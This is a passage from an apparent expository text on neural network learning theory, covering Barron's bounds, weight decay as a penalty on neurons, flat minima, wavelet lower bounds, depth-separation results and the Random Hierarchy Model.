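For $C_f=1$ and 100 inputs, an error of 0.01 requires about 17 million examples if the remaining constant is one. Stone's rate for smoothness 2 would require $10^{52}$ examples. Schmidt-Hieber notes that a Fourier series estimator can reach the same rate as networks, so this advantage is not unique to them.

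The curse of dimensionality can still enter through $C_f$, which grows exponentially with $d$ for most functions of the distance $|x|$ from the origin alone. But for a ridge function $g(w\cdot x)$, which varies only along one direction $w$ of length 1, $C_f$ equals $C_g$ in any dimension. For the Gaussian bump $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, it is at most $\sqrt d$.

$C_f$ is also finite on bounded sets if $f$ has $\lfloor d/2\rfloor+2$ continuous derivatives. With eight inputs that means six derivatives, and Stone's rate for general functions with that smoothness is $n^{-3/5}$, which is better than $n^{-1/2}$. So the theorem adds little for very smooth functions. It is most useful for functions like $g(w\cdot x)$, which may be fairly rough, but only in a few directions.

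Barron noted that his result avoids the curse of dimensionality in accuracy but not in computation. One can add the units one at a time without losing the $1/K$ rate, but he knew of no algorithm that provably finds good units in time polynomial in $d$.

### Weight decay as a penalty on neurons

Parhi and Nowak work with ReLU units and the penalty that people actually use in training. As in Zhang and Wang's parallel networks, training can rescale each unit's weights without changing the output. With one hidden layer, the weight-decay penalty at the best scaling is

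$$\sum_{k=1}^K |v_k|\,\|w_k\| .$$

Each term is how much the slope changes across that unit's crease. Weight decay penalises each neuron in proportion to its size, although it looks like a squared penalty. The lasso penalises the coefficients of a linear regression in the same way, and such penalties tend to set many coefficients to exactly zero. Parhi and Nowak proved that, however wide the network, some best fit uses at most $n-(d+1)$ units plus a linear function.

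In one dimension, the sum is the total change of slope. A bend from slope 0 to slope 1 adds 1 to the sum, whether it is sharp or gradual. The cubic smoothing spline, a kernel method, instead penalises the integral of the squared second derivative. Spreading the same bend evenly over a width $\delta$ then gives a penalty of $1/\delta$, so a sharp corner has an infinite penalty. Parhi and Nowak fitted both methods to a function that oscillates rapidly in some places and slowly in others. With a strong penalty, the spline flattened the rapid oscillations, and with a weak one it followed the noise in the slower regions. The network fitted both kinds of region well. They tuned the penalties by hand and judged the fits by eye, so the experiment only illustrates the theory.

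The class of targets is defined by extending this penalty to functions that are not finite networks. The Radon transform gives the integral of $f$ over every hyperplane, indexed by the hyperplane's direction and its offset from the origin. After a suitable filter and two derivatives in the offset, a ReLU unit becomes a single spike at its direction and offset, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at one point. A function belongs to the class if the absolute sizes of its spikes, including any continuous spread of infinitely small ones, have a bounded total. For a finite network, this total is the weight-decay penalty above. The class therefore consists of functions with sparse expansions in neurons rather than wavelets. It contains every ridge function whose profile $g$ has two square-integrable derivatives, as well as functions with $d+1$ square-integrable derivatives in all directions.

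A network with $K$ units approximates any function in the class to within about $K^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$ at every input. Balancing the square of this error against an estimation error of about $K/n$ gives $K=n^{d/(2d+3)}$ and the rate $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The table shows how many examples are needed for an error of 0.01 at this rate and at the earlier lower bound for linear methods, $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

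| Inputs $d$ | Shallow network with weight decay | Linear estimator, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 460 |
| 8 | 2,800 | $2.2\times10^7$ |
| 100 | 8,700 | $5\times10^{68}$ |

These gaps are as large as any that Suzuki, or Hayakawa and Suzuki, found for deep networks, and they come from a single hidden layer. A deep network that beats kernel methods through sparsity therefore does not show that depth helps, because one trained layer is enough to adapt the building blocks to the data.

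### Flat minima without weight decay

The guarantee depends on the penalty. Gradient descent without weight decay also favours some solutions over others, because it cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharply curved. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature $\lambda$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $|1-\eta\lambda|$, so the distance grows if $\lambda>2/\eta$. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied whether this preference for flat minima can replace weight decay in networks with one hidden layer.

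They prove that flatness limits a weighted version of the same sum,

$$\sum_{k=1}^K |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k .$$

The factor $g_k$ contains the square of the fraction of examples on which unit $k$ is active, which is 0.0001 for a unit that responds to 1% of the examples. If the inputs are uniform on the unit ball and the unit's crease lies at distance $t$ from the centre, $g_k$ behaves like $(1-t)^{d+2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For $t=0.9$ this is 0.001 when $d=1$ and $10^{-12}$ when $d=10$, so large units with creases near the surface of the ball are barely penalised.

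A high-dimensional ball has room for a great many of them. A crease at depth $\delta$ below the surface cuts off a cap with a volume of about $\delta^{(d+1)/2}$, and about $\delta^{-(d-1)/2}$ such caps fit side by side. Consider targets that have a bump of full height on some caps and none on the others. When $n\delta^{(d+1)/2}$ is small, most caps contain no example, so no method can tell which bumps are present. The caps have a total volume of about $\delta$, and so the squared error is about $\delta$ too. The largest depth at which this happens gives

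$$n^{-2/(d+1)},$$

the lower bound that Liang and colleagues prove for every estimator on this class. With ten inputs, an error of 0.01 takes $10^{11}$ examples.

Gradient descent seems to find such solutions. Liang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs, which needs no creases. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most 10% of the data but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was about 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055. Because the step size also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

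Flatness still guarantees that the gap between training error and prediction error goes to zero, but only at a rate of $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$. The guarantee can be better or worse depending on the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove a rate of $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, independent of $d$, when the inputs lie in a collection of $m$-dimensional balls. For $m=3$, halving the bound still takes 1,024 times as many examples. If all the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, the guarantee disappears, because a flat crease can cut any one point off from all the others. Liang and colleagues construct networks that fit every training output, noise included, while satisfying the flatness condition.

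Because these theorems cover only one hidden layer, they do not show whether deeper networks trained without weight decay have the same weakness. Like the results with weight decay, they are therefore not an argument for depth.

### Five targets

The next table applies both explanations to five targets. All except the step have eight inputs, and all the smooth pieces have smoothness 2. The rates omit constants and logarithms. "Unknown" marks cases that no theorem discussed so far settles.

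| Target | Rate from composition | Rate from a sparse expansion | Is one hidden layer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x_1)+\cdots+f_8(x_8)$ | $n^{-4/5}$ (proved) | $n^{-4/5}$ (proved) | Yes (proved) |
| $h(x_1+\cdots+x_8)$ | $n^{-4/5}$ (proved) | $n^{-1/3}$ in wavelets (proved) | Yes (proved) |
| Step function of one variable | None, because of the jump (proved) | $n^{-1}$ (proved) | Yes, with two units (proved) |
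| $f_1(x_1)\cdots f_8(x_8)$ | $n^{-4/5}$ (proved) | $n^{-4/5}$ (proved) | For $n^{-1/2}$, yes (proved); for $n^{-4/5}$, unknown |
| Binary tree of two-variable functions | $n^{-2/3}$ (proved) | $n^{-1/3}$ in wavelets (proved) | No (conjectured) |

A linear estimator can match the rate of a deep network on the additive function, provided we know that the target is additive. It uses a series of one-variable wavelets for each input and reaches $n^{-4/5}$ without using the data to choose which wavelets to include.

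Only the sparse-expansion explanation applies to the step function. One hidden layer can approximate a step with two steep units, but they need large weights. A ramp of width $\delta$ has a weight-decay penalty of $2/\delta$, which grows without bound as $\delta$ goes to zero. A true step therefore lies outside Parhi and Nowak's class, and their guarantee for weight decay does not cover it.

### Why wavelets fail on a function of a sum

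Sparsity and hierarchical composition give different convergence rates for functions of the form $h(x_1+\cdots+x_d)$. Schmidt-Hieber proves that if $h$ has smoothness $\alpha\le1$, deep networks reach the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$ up to logarithmic factors, while wavelet series cannot do better than $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$.

In his setting the inputs are uniform on the cube and the noise has variance 1. Each basis function is a product of $d$ one-variable wavelets, one per input, and the target has a coefficient $\theta_\lambda$ on each product. The natural estimate of $\theta_\lambda$ is the average of $Y_i$ times the basis function at $X_i$. It is correct on average, and the noise alone gives it a variance of at least $1/n$. The estimator keeps the coefficients in some set $I$ and replaces the others with zero. Because the basis functions are orthonormal, the squared errors add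 up:

$$R\;\ge\;\sum_{\lambda\in I}\frac1n+\sum_{\lambda\notin I}\theta_\lambda^2\;\ge\;\sum_\lambda\min\Big(\frac1n,\theta_\lambda^2\Big).$$

A hard target is therefore one with as many coefficients as possible of size $n^{-1/2}$ or more. Schmidt-Hieber takes $h$ to be a periodic wave with a period of about $2^{-j}$ and a height of about $2^{-j\alpha}$, which is as tall as the smoothness condition allows. A product of wavelets at scale $j$ is nonzero only on a small cube with sides of about $2^{-j}$. If we move this cube by one period along any axis, the sum $x_1+\cdots+x_d$ changes by exactly one period and $h$ looks the same as before. All the cubes that we can reach in this way have the same coefficient, and there are about $2^{jd}$ of them. The basis function has a height of about $2^{jd/2}$ on a cube of volume $2^{-jd}$, so the shared coefficient is about

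$$2^{-j\alpha}\cdot2^{jd/2}\cdot2^{-jd}=2^{-j(2\alpha+d)/2}.$$

This estimate would fail if the positive and negative parts of the wavelets cancelled, so the proof uses a wave whose shape prevents this. For two inputs and the Haar wavelet, the rising half of each period is proportional to $(x_1+x_2)^2=x_1^2+2x_1x_2+x_2^2$, with the corner of the cube as origin. The period is long enough, relative to the cube, that each wavelet overlaps only the rising half. The Haar wavelet integrates to zero, so $x_1^2$ drops out when we integrate over $x_2$, and $x_2^2$ drops out when we integrate over $x_1$. The term $2x_1x_2$ remains and makes the coefficient nonzero. With more inputs or other wavelets, a higher power works in the same way.

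It remains to choose the scale. The squared coefficient equals $1/n$ when $2^j\approx n^{1/(2\alpha+d)}$. Each of the $2^{jd}$ coefficients then contributes $1/n$ to the error, whether the estimator keeps it or not, for a total of

$$\frac{2^{jd}}{n}\approx n^{d/(2\alpha+d)-1}=n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)} .$$

With $\alpha=1$ and eight inputs, this rate is $n^{-1/5}$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ for the network. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes $10^{10}$ examples, compared with a thousand for the network. The argument extends to higher smoothness if the wavelets also cancel low powers of $x$, which gives the $n^{-1/3}$ rate in the table.

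The theorem requires a set $I$ that does not depend on the data, so strictly speaking it does not cover thresholding. But the lower bound holds even if $I$ is the best possible set for the target. Knowing which coefficients are large would not help, because too many of them are large. The function is not sparse in this basis, even though it is as simple as a function of one variable.

The function $h(x_1+\dots+x_d)$ is sparse in a dictionary of neurons, so one hidden layer is enough. If every unit uses the direction $(1,\dots,1)$, the network is a piecewise linear function of the sum of the inputs. *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that one hidden layer with $m$ units can represent any continuous piecewise linear function of one variable with $m$ pieces. For smoothness $\beta$ between 1 and 2, $m$ pieces approximate $h$ to within about $m^{-\beta}$. Schmidt-Hieber's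 inequality for the prediction error holds for any number of hidden layers, including one, so we can balance $m^{-2\beta}$ against $m/n$ as before. This gives $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ up to logarithms, the same rate as for a deep network. The additive function can be handled similarly, with a separate group of units for each input.

The error rate from this argument stops improving above smoothness 2, because straight pieces cannot approximate a curve with error smaller than order $m^{-2}$. Deep ReLU networks can achieve a smaller error by folding, but they would have the same advantage for a smooth function of a single input.

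### Products and trees

Sparsity and hierarchical composition both predict a fast rate for the product, although the logarithmic factor for the sparse expansion grows with the number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer also avoids the curse of dimensionality in the exponent of its rate. If each factor of the product has two continuous derivatives, Barron's rules for combining functions show that $C_f$ is finite for the product, so a shallow network reaches a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

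The bound on the constant $C_f$, however, can grow exponentially with the number of factors. If $a=\int|\hat f_i|$ and $c=\int|\omega||\hat f_i|$ are the same for every factor, the rules bound $C_f$ for a product of $d$ factors by $d\,a^{d-1}c$. With eight factors and $c=1$, the bound is 8 if $a=1$ and 1,024 if $a=2$. The number of units needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the square of $C_f$, so the second case needs about 16,000 times as many. Barron states that $C_f$ itself is exponentially large for many products. In 1994 he suggested, without proving it, that networks with more layers might do better on some of them.

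Exact multiplication does favour depth. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* gives a construction (2016) that multiplies $d$ inputs with one hidden layer of $2^d$ smooth units, one for every choice of signs $s_i=\pm1$:

$$\sum_{s}\,s_1\cdots s_d\;\sigma(s_1x_1+\cdots+s_dx_d)\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times x_1\cdots x_d .$$

When $\sigma$ is expanded in powers of its argument, any term that lacks some $x_i$ appears once with $s_i=1$ and once with $s_i=-1$, with opposite signs, and cancels. For small inputs, the product is the largest term left. The $2^d$ units used here match the minimum that Rolnick and Tegmark prove for arbitrarily high accuracy. More generally, $x_1^{r_1}\cdots x_d^{r_d}$ takes $(r_1+1)\cdots(r_d+1)$ units, so $x_1^2x_2^3$ takes 12. The count grows linearly with the power of any one variable but exponentially with the number of variables multiplied together.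 At a fixed accuracy, however, a shallow network may need far fewer units, and a learner with noisy data never needs more accuracy than the noise allows.

For ReLU units, Poggio and colleagues conjecture a similar exponential count and cite a theorem of Håstad in support. On inputs of $\pm1$, the product is the parity function, which is $1$ if the number of minus signs is even and $-1$ if it is odd. Håstad proved that shallow circuits of AND and OR gates need exponential size to compute parity. But a ReLU unit can add up its inputs, which those gates cannot do, and parity depends only on the sum of the inputs. For eight inputs, the sum takes nine values, and a zigzag with eight linear pieces gives the correct parity at each of them, so eight ReLU units in one hidden layer compute parity exactly. Håstad's theorem therefore does not support the conjecture. The conjecture may still be true,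 since matching the product on inputs of $\pm1$ is much easier than matching it everywhere.

The composition explanation's strongest claim is about binary-tree targets, which are also the targets for which we know least about shallow networks. For eight inputs, Barron's condition requires six derivatives and Parhi and Nowak's requires nine, so neither applies to a target of smoothness 2. Shallow networks therefore have no dimension-free guarantee on general trees, but this does not prove that they fail.

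The bound for wavelets carries over to binary trees because $h(x_1+\cdots+x_8)$ is itself one, which adds its inputs in pairs and applies $h$ at the top. Wavelet series can therefore do no better than $n^{-1/3}$ on the class of binary trees. But a shallow network learns this tree as fast as a deep one does, so a proof that trees need depth has to use a tree whose intermediate results do not reduce to a single weighted sum.

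## Functions that need more than one hidden layer

A depth separation is a proof that some function takes far fewer resources to approximate with a deeper network than with any shallower one. Most of these proofs count hidden units. The number of units is a poor guide to generalisation, because practical networks often have more weights than examples and still generalise well if the weights stay small. A separation can explain why deep networks generalise better only if it shows that shallow networks need far more examples to learn functions that resemble real tasks. The early separations aimed only to find a function that a shallow network of reasonable size cannot approximate.

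### The early separations

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks*, used the same repeated folding as Schmidt-Hieber's construction of the parabola, but with a tent of height 1 every time. $L$ folds produce a sawtooth on $[0,1]$ with $2^{L-1}$ teeth and $2^L-1$ creases. At three units per fold, ten folds take 30 units across ten hidden layers, compared with 1,023 units in a single hidden layer.

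Allowing a shallower network to approximate a function, rather than compute it exactly, doesn't help much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a theorem that, for every large enough $L$, there is a sawtooth function that a network with about $L^2$ layers and $L^2$ units computes exactly, while every ReLU network with at most $L$ layers and $2^L$ units has an average absolute error of at least $1/32$. The shallower network has too few linear pieces, so many of them stretch across several teeth, and a straight line cannot follow alternating peaks and valleys. The sawtooth has only one input, so the theorem has no bearing on the curse of dimensionality.

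*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2016) compares networks with one and two hidden layers on inputs in $d$ dimensions. The target function is approximately radial, meaning that it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, and it oscillates as that distance grows. A network with two hidden layers can compute $x_1^2+\cdots+x_d^2$ in the first and apply a function of one variable to the result in the second. A shallow network learns $h(x_1+\cdots+x_d)$ as fast as a deep one, so the deep network's advantage on the radial target comes from the need to square the inputs first.

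Eldan and Shamir's proof is based on frequencies. A single unit varies along only one direction, so all its frequencies lie on a line through the origin. The input distribution they chose thickens this line into a tube. The target function's frequencies point in every direction, and in high dimensions covering them takes exponentially many tubes.

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, used pairs of unit vectors $x$ and $x'$ and the target $\sin(\pi d^3\langle x,x'\rangle)$, where $\langle x,x'\rangle$ is their inner product. If no weight exceeds $2^d$, a shallow network needs a number of units that grows like $2^{cd\log d}$ for some constant $c$. The mechanism is easier to see in a newer version by Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, which has standard Gaussian inputs and a proof checked by computer.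 Its target is

$$F(x)=\sin\big(4\pi\sqrt d\,\|x\|^2\big).$$

We can split any function into polynomial parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on that are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution. $F$ oscillates so fast that a fixed share of it has degree $d$ or higher. Rotating the inputs leaves $F$ unchanged, so a unit contributes only through its average over all rotations. Averaging shrinks the unit's degree-$n$ part by a factor of $\sqrt{K_n}$, where $K_n$ is the average of $V_1^n$ for a random unit vector $V$. A coordinate of $V$ is usually around $1/\sqrt d$, so its $d$-th power is tiny, and $K_d\le2^{-d/2}$. Each unit of size $M$ can therefore account for at most about $M\,2^{-d/4}$ of the target, so a shallow network needs at least on the order of $2^{d/4}/M$ units.

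The minimum size of a shallow network grows exponentially with $d$, but it exceeds the width of the deeper network only when $d$ is large. With an allowed error of 0.1 and all unknown constants set to one, the formulas of Bortolotto and colleagues give a minimum of 3,200 shallow units at $d=100$, while their network with two hidden layers has a width of 100 million. At $d=200$, the shallow minimum is 28 billion units and the deeper network's width is 1.1 billion.

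### Whether the targets oscillate too much

At $d=100$, Daniely's target completes half a million cycles as the inner product changes by 1. Hardly any task that people care about varies this quickly, since small changes to a photograph or sentence rarely change the right answer. The oscillation may also stop deep networks from learning the target in practice, even though they can represent it.

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, make the objection precise. Dividing a function by 100 makes it 100 times less steep, but also shrinks an error of 0.1 to 0.001. Rescaling can trade steepness, accuracy and domain size against one another in this way. After rescaling to bounded slope and a domain of about the size of the unit ball, Daniely's lower bound applies only at accuracies of about $d^{-3}$ or finer, and Eldan and Shamir's at $d^{-5}$. For $d=100$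 these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-10}$, which a learner with noisy data seldom reaches. Earlier work by Safran and co-authors had also shown that a shallow network of polynomial width can approximate any radial function if slope, accuracy and domain are all fixed, which rules out a better result for radial functions.

The 2024 paper therefore uses a different kind of function. Its target has bounded slope and its inputs lie in the unit ball, yet a shallow network cannot reach an error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in $d$. Two hidden layers of polynomial size can reach any accuracy. The core of the target is a function of $2d$ bits, which asks whether

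$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2+\cdots+x_dy_d$$

is odd or even. With two hidden layers this is easy. The unit $\sigma(x_i+y_i-1)$ equals $x_iy_i$ on bits, and a zigzag in the second hidden layer reads off the parity of the sum. One hidden layer can compute the parity of $x_1+\cdots+x_d$ with the same zigzag, but no weighted sum of the inputs gives the sum of products.

Circuit theorists had proved that one hidden layer of threshold gates needs exponential size to compute this function exactly, if the weights are not too large. This left open whether a smaller network with one hidden layer could be right on most inputs. To rule this out, Safran and colleagues randomise each input in a way that preserves the answer, and average the network's output over many randomised copies. If the network is right often enough, the average is right on every input. The averaged network is wider but still has only one hidden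 layer, so its existence would contradict the circuit theorem.

This answers the objection about steepness, but the target function is still strange because its value changes with $x_i$ whenever $y_i=1$. The input distribution is also unusual, since most of its mass lies close to exponentially many separate points. An unusual distribution seems hard to avoid, because Hsu and co-authors proved that shallow networks of polynomial width can approximate every function of bounded slope to a fixed accuracy when inputs are uniform on a cube.

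### Counting examples instead of units

*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a statement about generalisation. Its results concern the number of training examples needed to learn a function, with no limit on network width. Depth in the paper means the number of layers of weights, so a "depth 2" network has one hidden layer and a "depth 3" network has two.

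Width no longer limits the network, so the size of the weights has to. The representation cost of a function $f$ with $H$ hidden layers is

$$\mathrm{cost}_H(f)=\inf\ \frac{\text{sum of all squared weights and biases}}{H+1},$$

where the infimum runs over all networks with $H$ hidden layers, of any width, that compute $f$. Training with weight decay amounts to minimising the training error plus a multiple of this cost. Parkinson and colleagues study every learning rule that picks a function for which no alternative is better on one of the two quantities without being worse on the other. Weight decay of any strength is such a rule.

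The inputs are again random pairs of unit vectors, and the outputs have no noise. The target is

$$f(x,x')=\psi\big(\sqrt d\,\langle x,x'\rangle\big),$$

where $\psi$ is a sawtooth with $3d$ cycles between $-1$ and 1 and is zero elsewhere. The inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so the factor $\sqrt d$ spreads the inputs over the teeth.

Every shallow network with a weight norm below $2^{Cd}$, for some constant $C$, has a mean squared error of at least 0.00027 on the target. Barron's sampling argument shows that a shallow network with weight norm $R$ can be reduced to about $3R^2/\epsilon^2$ units while its output changes by at most $\epsilon$ in root mean square. If a shallow network with a small weight norm were close to the target, a narrow one would be too, and Daniely's argument rules that out.

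Fitting the sample costs far less. Random points on high-dimensional spheres lie far apart, so a shallow network can fit them one by one without large weights. With probability at least one half, some shallow network fits all $n$ examples exactly at a cost of at most

$$45\,n^{(d+3)/(d-1)},$$

which for $d=100$ is about $45\,n^{1.04}$. The learned function cannot cost more than this network, because the network already has zero training error and would then be better on both counts. Unless $n$ is exponential in $d$, the learned function is therefore too cheap to be close to the target. Extra width doesn't help, and neither does choosing the penalty strength with full knowledge of the target.

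The same comparison works in favour of two hidden layers. For unit vectors, $\langle x,x'\rangle=(\|x+x'\|^2-2)/2$, which is a sum of one-variable functions, so one hidden layer can approximate it. The next adds the sawtooth with about $6d$ units. The whole network costs on the order of $d^{5/2}$, and the learned network costs no more, up to a constant. For networks with two hidden layers and cost at most $M$, training error and prediction error differ by at most about $M^3/\sqrt n$. Substituting $M=d^{5/2}$ gives an error of at most $\epsilon$ from about

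$$n=\frac{d^{15}}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples, a number that is polynomial in $d$.

With constants set to one, the upper bound on the number of examples needed for an error of 0.01 at $d=100$ is $10^{34}$, although Parkinson and colleagues conjecture that fewer are enough. The lower bound is also loose. It guarantees only that the shallow network's expected error stays above 0.0001, while a constant prediction of zero has an error of about 0.2. The theorem therefore rules out accurate learning by shallow networks but not a fairly good approximation. The target function's slope also grows with $d$, and whether a similar separation in the number of examples exists for functions of bounded slope is an open question.

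### Why the reverse separation cannot occur

Parkinson and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any function that can be learned from a polynomial number of examples with one hidden layer can also be learned from a polynomial number with two.

Suppose the shallow rule learns a target from $m$ examples. Its output is then accurate, and by the argument above it costs at most about $m^{(d+3)/(d-1)}$. So a cheap and accurate shallow network exists. To turn it into a network with two hidden layers, we add a layer that passes the output on unchanged, using $t=\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)$. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, calculate the price for a version of the cost that ignores biases:

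$$\mathrm{cost}_2(f)\le\tfrac43\,\mathrm{cost}_1(f)+\tfrac23 .$$

The deep rule therefore also has a cheap and accurate network available, and the bound on the difference between training and prediction error does the rest. It needs at most about

$$\frac{\big(d+m^{(d+3)/(d-1)}\big)^6}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples, where $m$ is the number that the shallow rule needs for an error of $\epsilon/64$.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. If $m=1{,}000$, $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound for two hidden layers is about $10^{23}$. The theorem rules out an exponential disadvantage for the deeper network, but the shallow network could still learn from a small fraction of the examples the deeper one needs.

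### Whether squared weights make depth look cheap

The way weight size is measured affects these results. In a network with ten layers of weights and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the sum of squared weights by 4 but the output by 1,024. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, argue that many separations depend on this hidden amplification. They instead use the path norm, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. Doubling every weight multiplies the path norm and the output by the same factor.

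This norm is large for Telgarsky's sawtooth at any depth. Ten folds give 1,023 creases, and the slope changes by 2,048 at each one. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for functions of one variable, extra layers can at most halve the norm, so the sawtooth's norm is still at least a million. If we scale the tent down to a sixth of its height, repeated folding only shrinks it and adds no teeth.

They extend the criticism to the separations between one and two hidden layers, but it is weaker there. With two hidden layers, the path norm is at most about the representation cost to the power $3/2$, so a cost of order $d^{5/2}$ becomes a norm of order $d^{15/4}$, which is still polynomial. With one hidden layer, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, so the target still requires an exponentially large norm. Amplification therefore cannot explain an exponential gap between one hidden layer and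 two, although it can explain the effect of a hundred layers on a sawtooth.

The pyramid $\max(0,\,1-|x_1|-\cdots-|x_d|)$ is a simpler example of a function that benefits from a second hidden layer. A network can represent it with $2d$ units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. With only one hidden layer and $d\ge2$, representing it exactly on the whole space requires an infinite weight norm. A shallow network might still approximate the pyramid on a bounded domain with a small weight norm.

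### What the targets owe to composition and to sparsity

Apart from the one-variable sawtooth, these targets all apply a function of one variable to a sum of simple nonlinear terms, such as $x_i^2$, $x_iy_i$ or $|x_i|$. They are compositionally sparse, and a network with two hidden layers approximates them by computing the inner sum first. Sparse expansions don't help, at least in the dictionary of single neurons that worked well for shallow networks on other targets. A high representation cost with one hidden layer means that no combination of neurons with a low cost approximates the target well. The proven advantages of depth therefore come from composition.

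This still doesn't settle the conjecture about binary trees, which is about how fast the error falls as the sample grows when the number of inputs $d$ is fixed, for example at eight. The separations fix the error and let $d$ grow, usually with a target that becomes steeper as $d$ increases. At $d=8$, a requirement of $2^{Cd}$ is a constant, so it need not affect the rate.

### From two hidden layers to a hundred

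These targets have one intermediate sum, so they give no reason to use a third hidden layer. Neither Nakhleh and Nowak nor Ongie and Parhi know whether any function needs more than two hidden layers to have a finite cost under their respective measures.

Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved the first exponential separation in the number of units between networks with any fixed number of hidden layers and networks with one more. The proof starts with a tent function of one coordinate, which no linear function can fit with a mean squared error below $1/12$. An extra hidden layer maps each of $2^d$ tiny cubes onto the whole original domain, which creates $2^d$ copies of the function. The cubes are placed so that no hyperplane meets more than $d$ of them. If a network's first hidden layer has $w$ units, their creases touch at most $wd$ cubes. On every other cube, that layer is linear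 and can be merged into the next one, so a network with one fewer hidden layer has to fit a complete copy. Repeating the argument removes the layers one at a time.

With 40 inputs, a network with 99 hidden layers needs a layer of at least 139 million units to bring the error below $1/24$. If the unknown constant is one, a network with 100 hidden layers needs only about 2.6 million units per layer. But each round shrinks the cubes by a factor of about $2^{-d^3}$, which for 40 inputs is around $10^{-19{,}000}$, and no realistic dataset has structure at such scales. Rescaling only replaces the tiny cubes with an exponentially large domain or an exponentially steep target.

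Better-behaved examples are missing because such separations are hard to prove. Vardi and Shamir proved that, for reasonably regular targets and inputs, an exponential separation between three hidden layers and some larger fixed number would solve a long-standing open problem about threshold circuits. For separations starting from five or more hidden layers, a proof would also have to get around a barrier that blocks most known methods of proving such bounds. The lack of a natural example is therefore only weak evidence that later layers are useless. This obstacle does not apply to the step from two hidden layers to three, where Safran gives a target on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ with a slope of at most $2\sqrt d$. Networks with two hidden layers need exponential width to compute it exactly, but they may be able to approximate it with far fewer units.

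*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* avoids extreme scales by letting the depth grow with the number of inputs. The target takes $d$ inputs of $\pm1$, multiplies them in pairs, multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, then adds up the products from all levels. Each level contributes equally to the variance. Both explanations apply because the target has only $d-1$ terms out of $2^d$ possible products, and each term is a product of two simpler ones. A learner that trains one layer at a time can therefore find the terms level by level. For $d=1{,}024$, it tests about 2.1 million candidates per layer instead of $2^{1024}$. The number of examples the learner needs is polynomial in $d$, although with constants set to one the formula gives about $10^{36}$ per layer.

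The paper also proves that networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width, smooth activations and small weight matrices have a root-mean-square error of at least $1/4$ on this target when $d$ is large. Without the conditions on activations and weights, one hidden layer is enough. A shallow ReLU network can compute the product of $k$ inputs with about $k$ units, using the same zigzag that computes parity. The products at each level involve $d$ inputs in total, and there are $\log_2d$ levels, so the network can represent the target with about $d\log_2d$ units, or roughly 10,000 for $d=1{,}024$. Whether a shallow ReLU network would need more examples than a deep one to learn this target remains open.

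## Experiments on artificial hierarchical data

Experiments can compare shallow and deep networks on the same composed task even where no proof exists. Real datasets are poorly suited to this because nobody knows the graph behind them. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks in which the experimenter fixes the graph and can count every possible input.

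### How the model generates an input

The model generates each input from its class label. It has $n_c$ class labels and $L$ vocabularies of $v$ symbols each, one per level. A label expands into $s$ symbols from the top vocabulary, each of these expands into $s$ symbols from the vocabulary below, and so on. After $L$ expansions, the result is a string of $d=s^L$ symbols, from which the network has to recover the label.

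Every label and every symbol has $m$ equivalent expansions, called synonyms, and the generator picks one at random each time. The synonyms are also chosen at random, but they stay fixed throughout a task. Two different symbols never share an expansion, so each string has only one possible label. This requires $mv$ different expansions out of the $v^s$ available, so $m$ can be at most $v^{s-1}$.

Here is a small case with two labels, three symbols per level, $s=2$, $L=2$ and $m=2$:

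$$\begin{aligned}
&1\to AB \text{ or } CA, \qquad 2\to BB \text{ or } AC,\\
&A\to ab \text{ or } cc, \qquad B\to ba \text{ or } ac, \qquad C\to bb \text{ or } ca.
\end{aligned}$$

Starting from label 1, we might pick $AB$, then $ab$ for $A$ and $ba$ for $B$, which gives the string $abba$. There are three choices between two options, so each label has eight strings. In general a string involves $(d-1)/(s-1)$ expansions, and the number of possible inputs is

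$$P_{\max}=n_c\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)} .$$

From the bottom up, each hidden symbol is a function of two input symbols, and the label is a function of two hidden symbols. The label is therefore a compositionally sparse function of the input, like the eight-variable tree but with discrete symbols instead of numbers.

The target has none of the simpler properties that could make it easy to learn. It is not smooth, because changing one symbol can change the label. For example, $abba$ has label 1 and $acba$ has label 2, but $ccba$, which differs from $abba$ in two places, has label 1. The label depends on every position, so a method cannot succeed by finding a few informative inputs. When $n_c=v$ and $m=v^{s-1}$, every string of length $d$ is a possible input, so the data are not low-dimensional either. Nothing in the construction gives the label a sparse expansion in a fixed basis such as wavelets.

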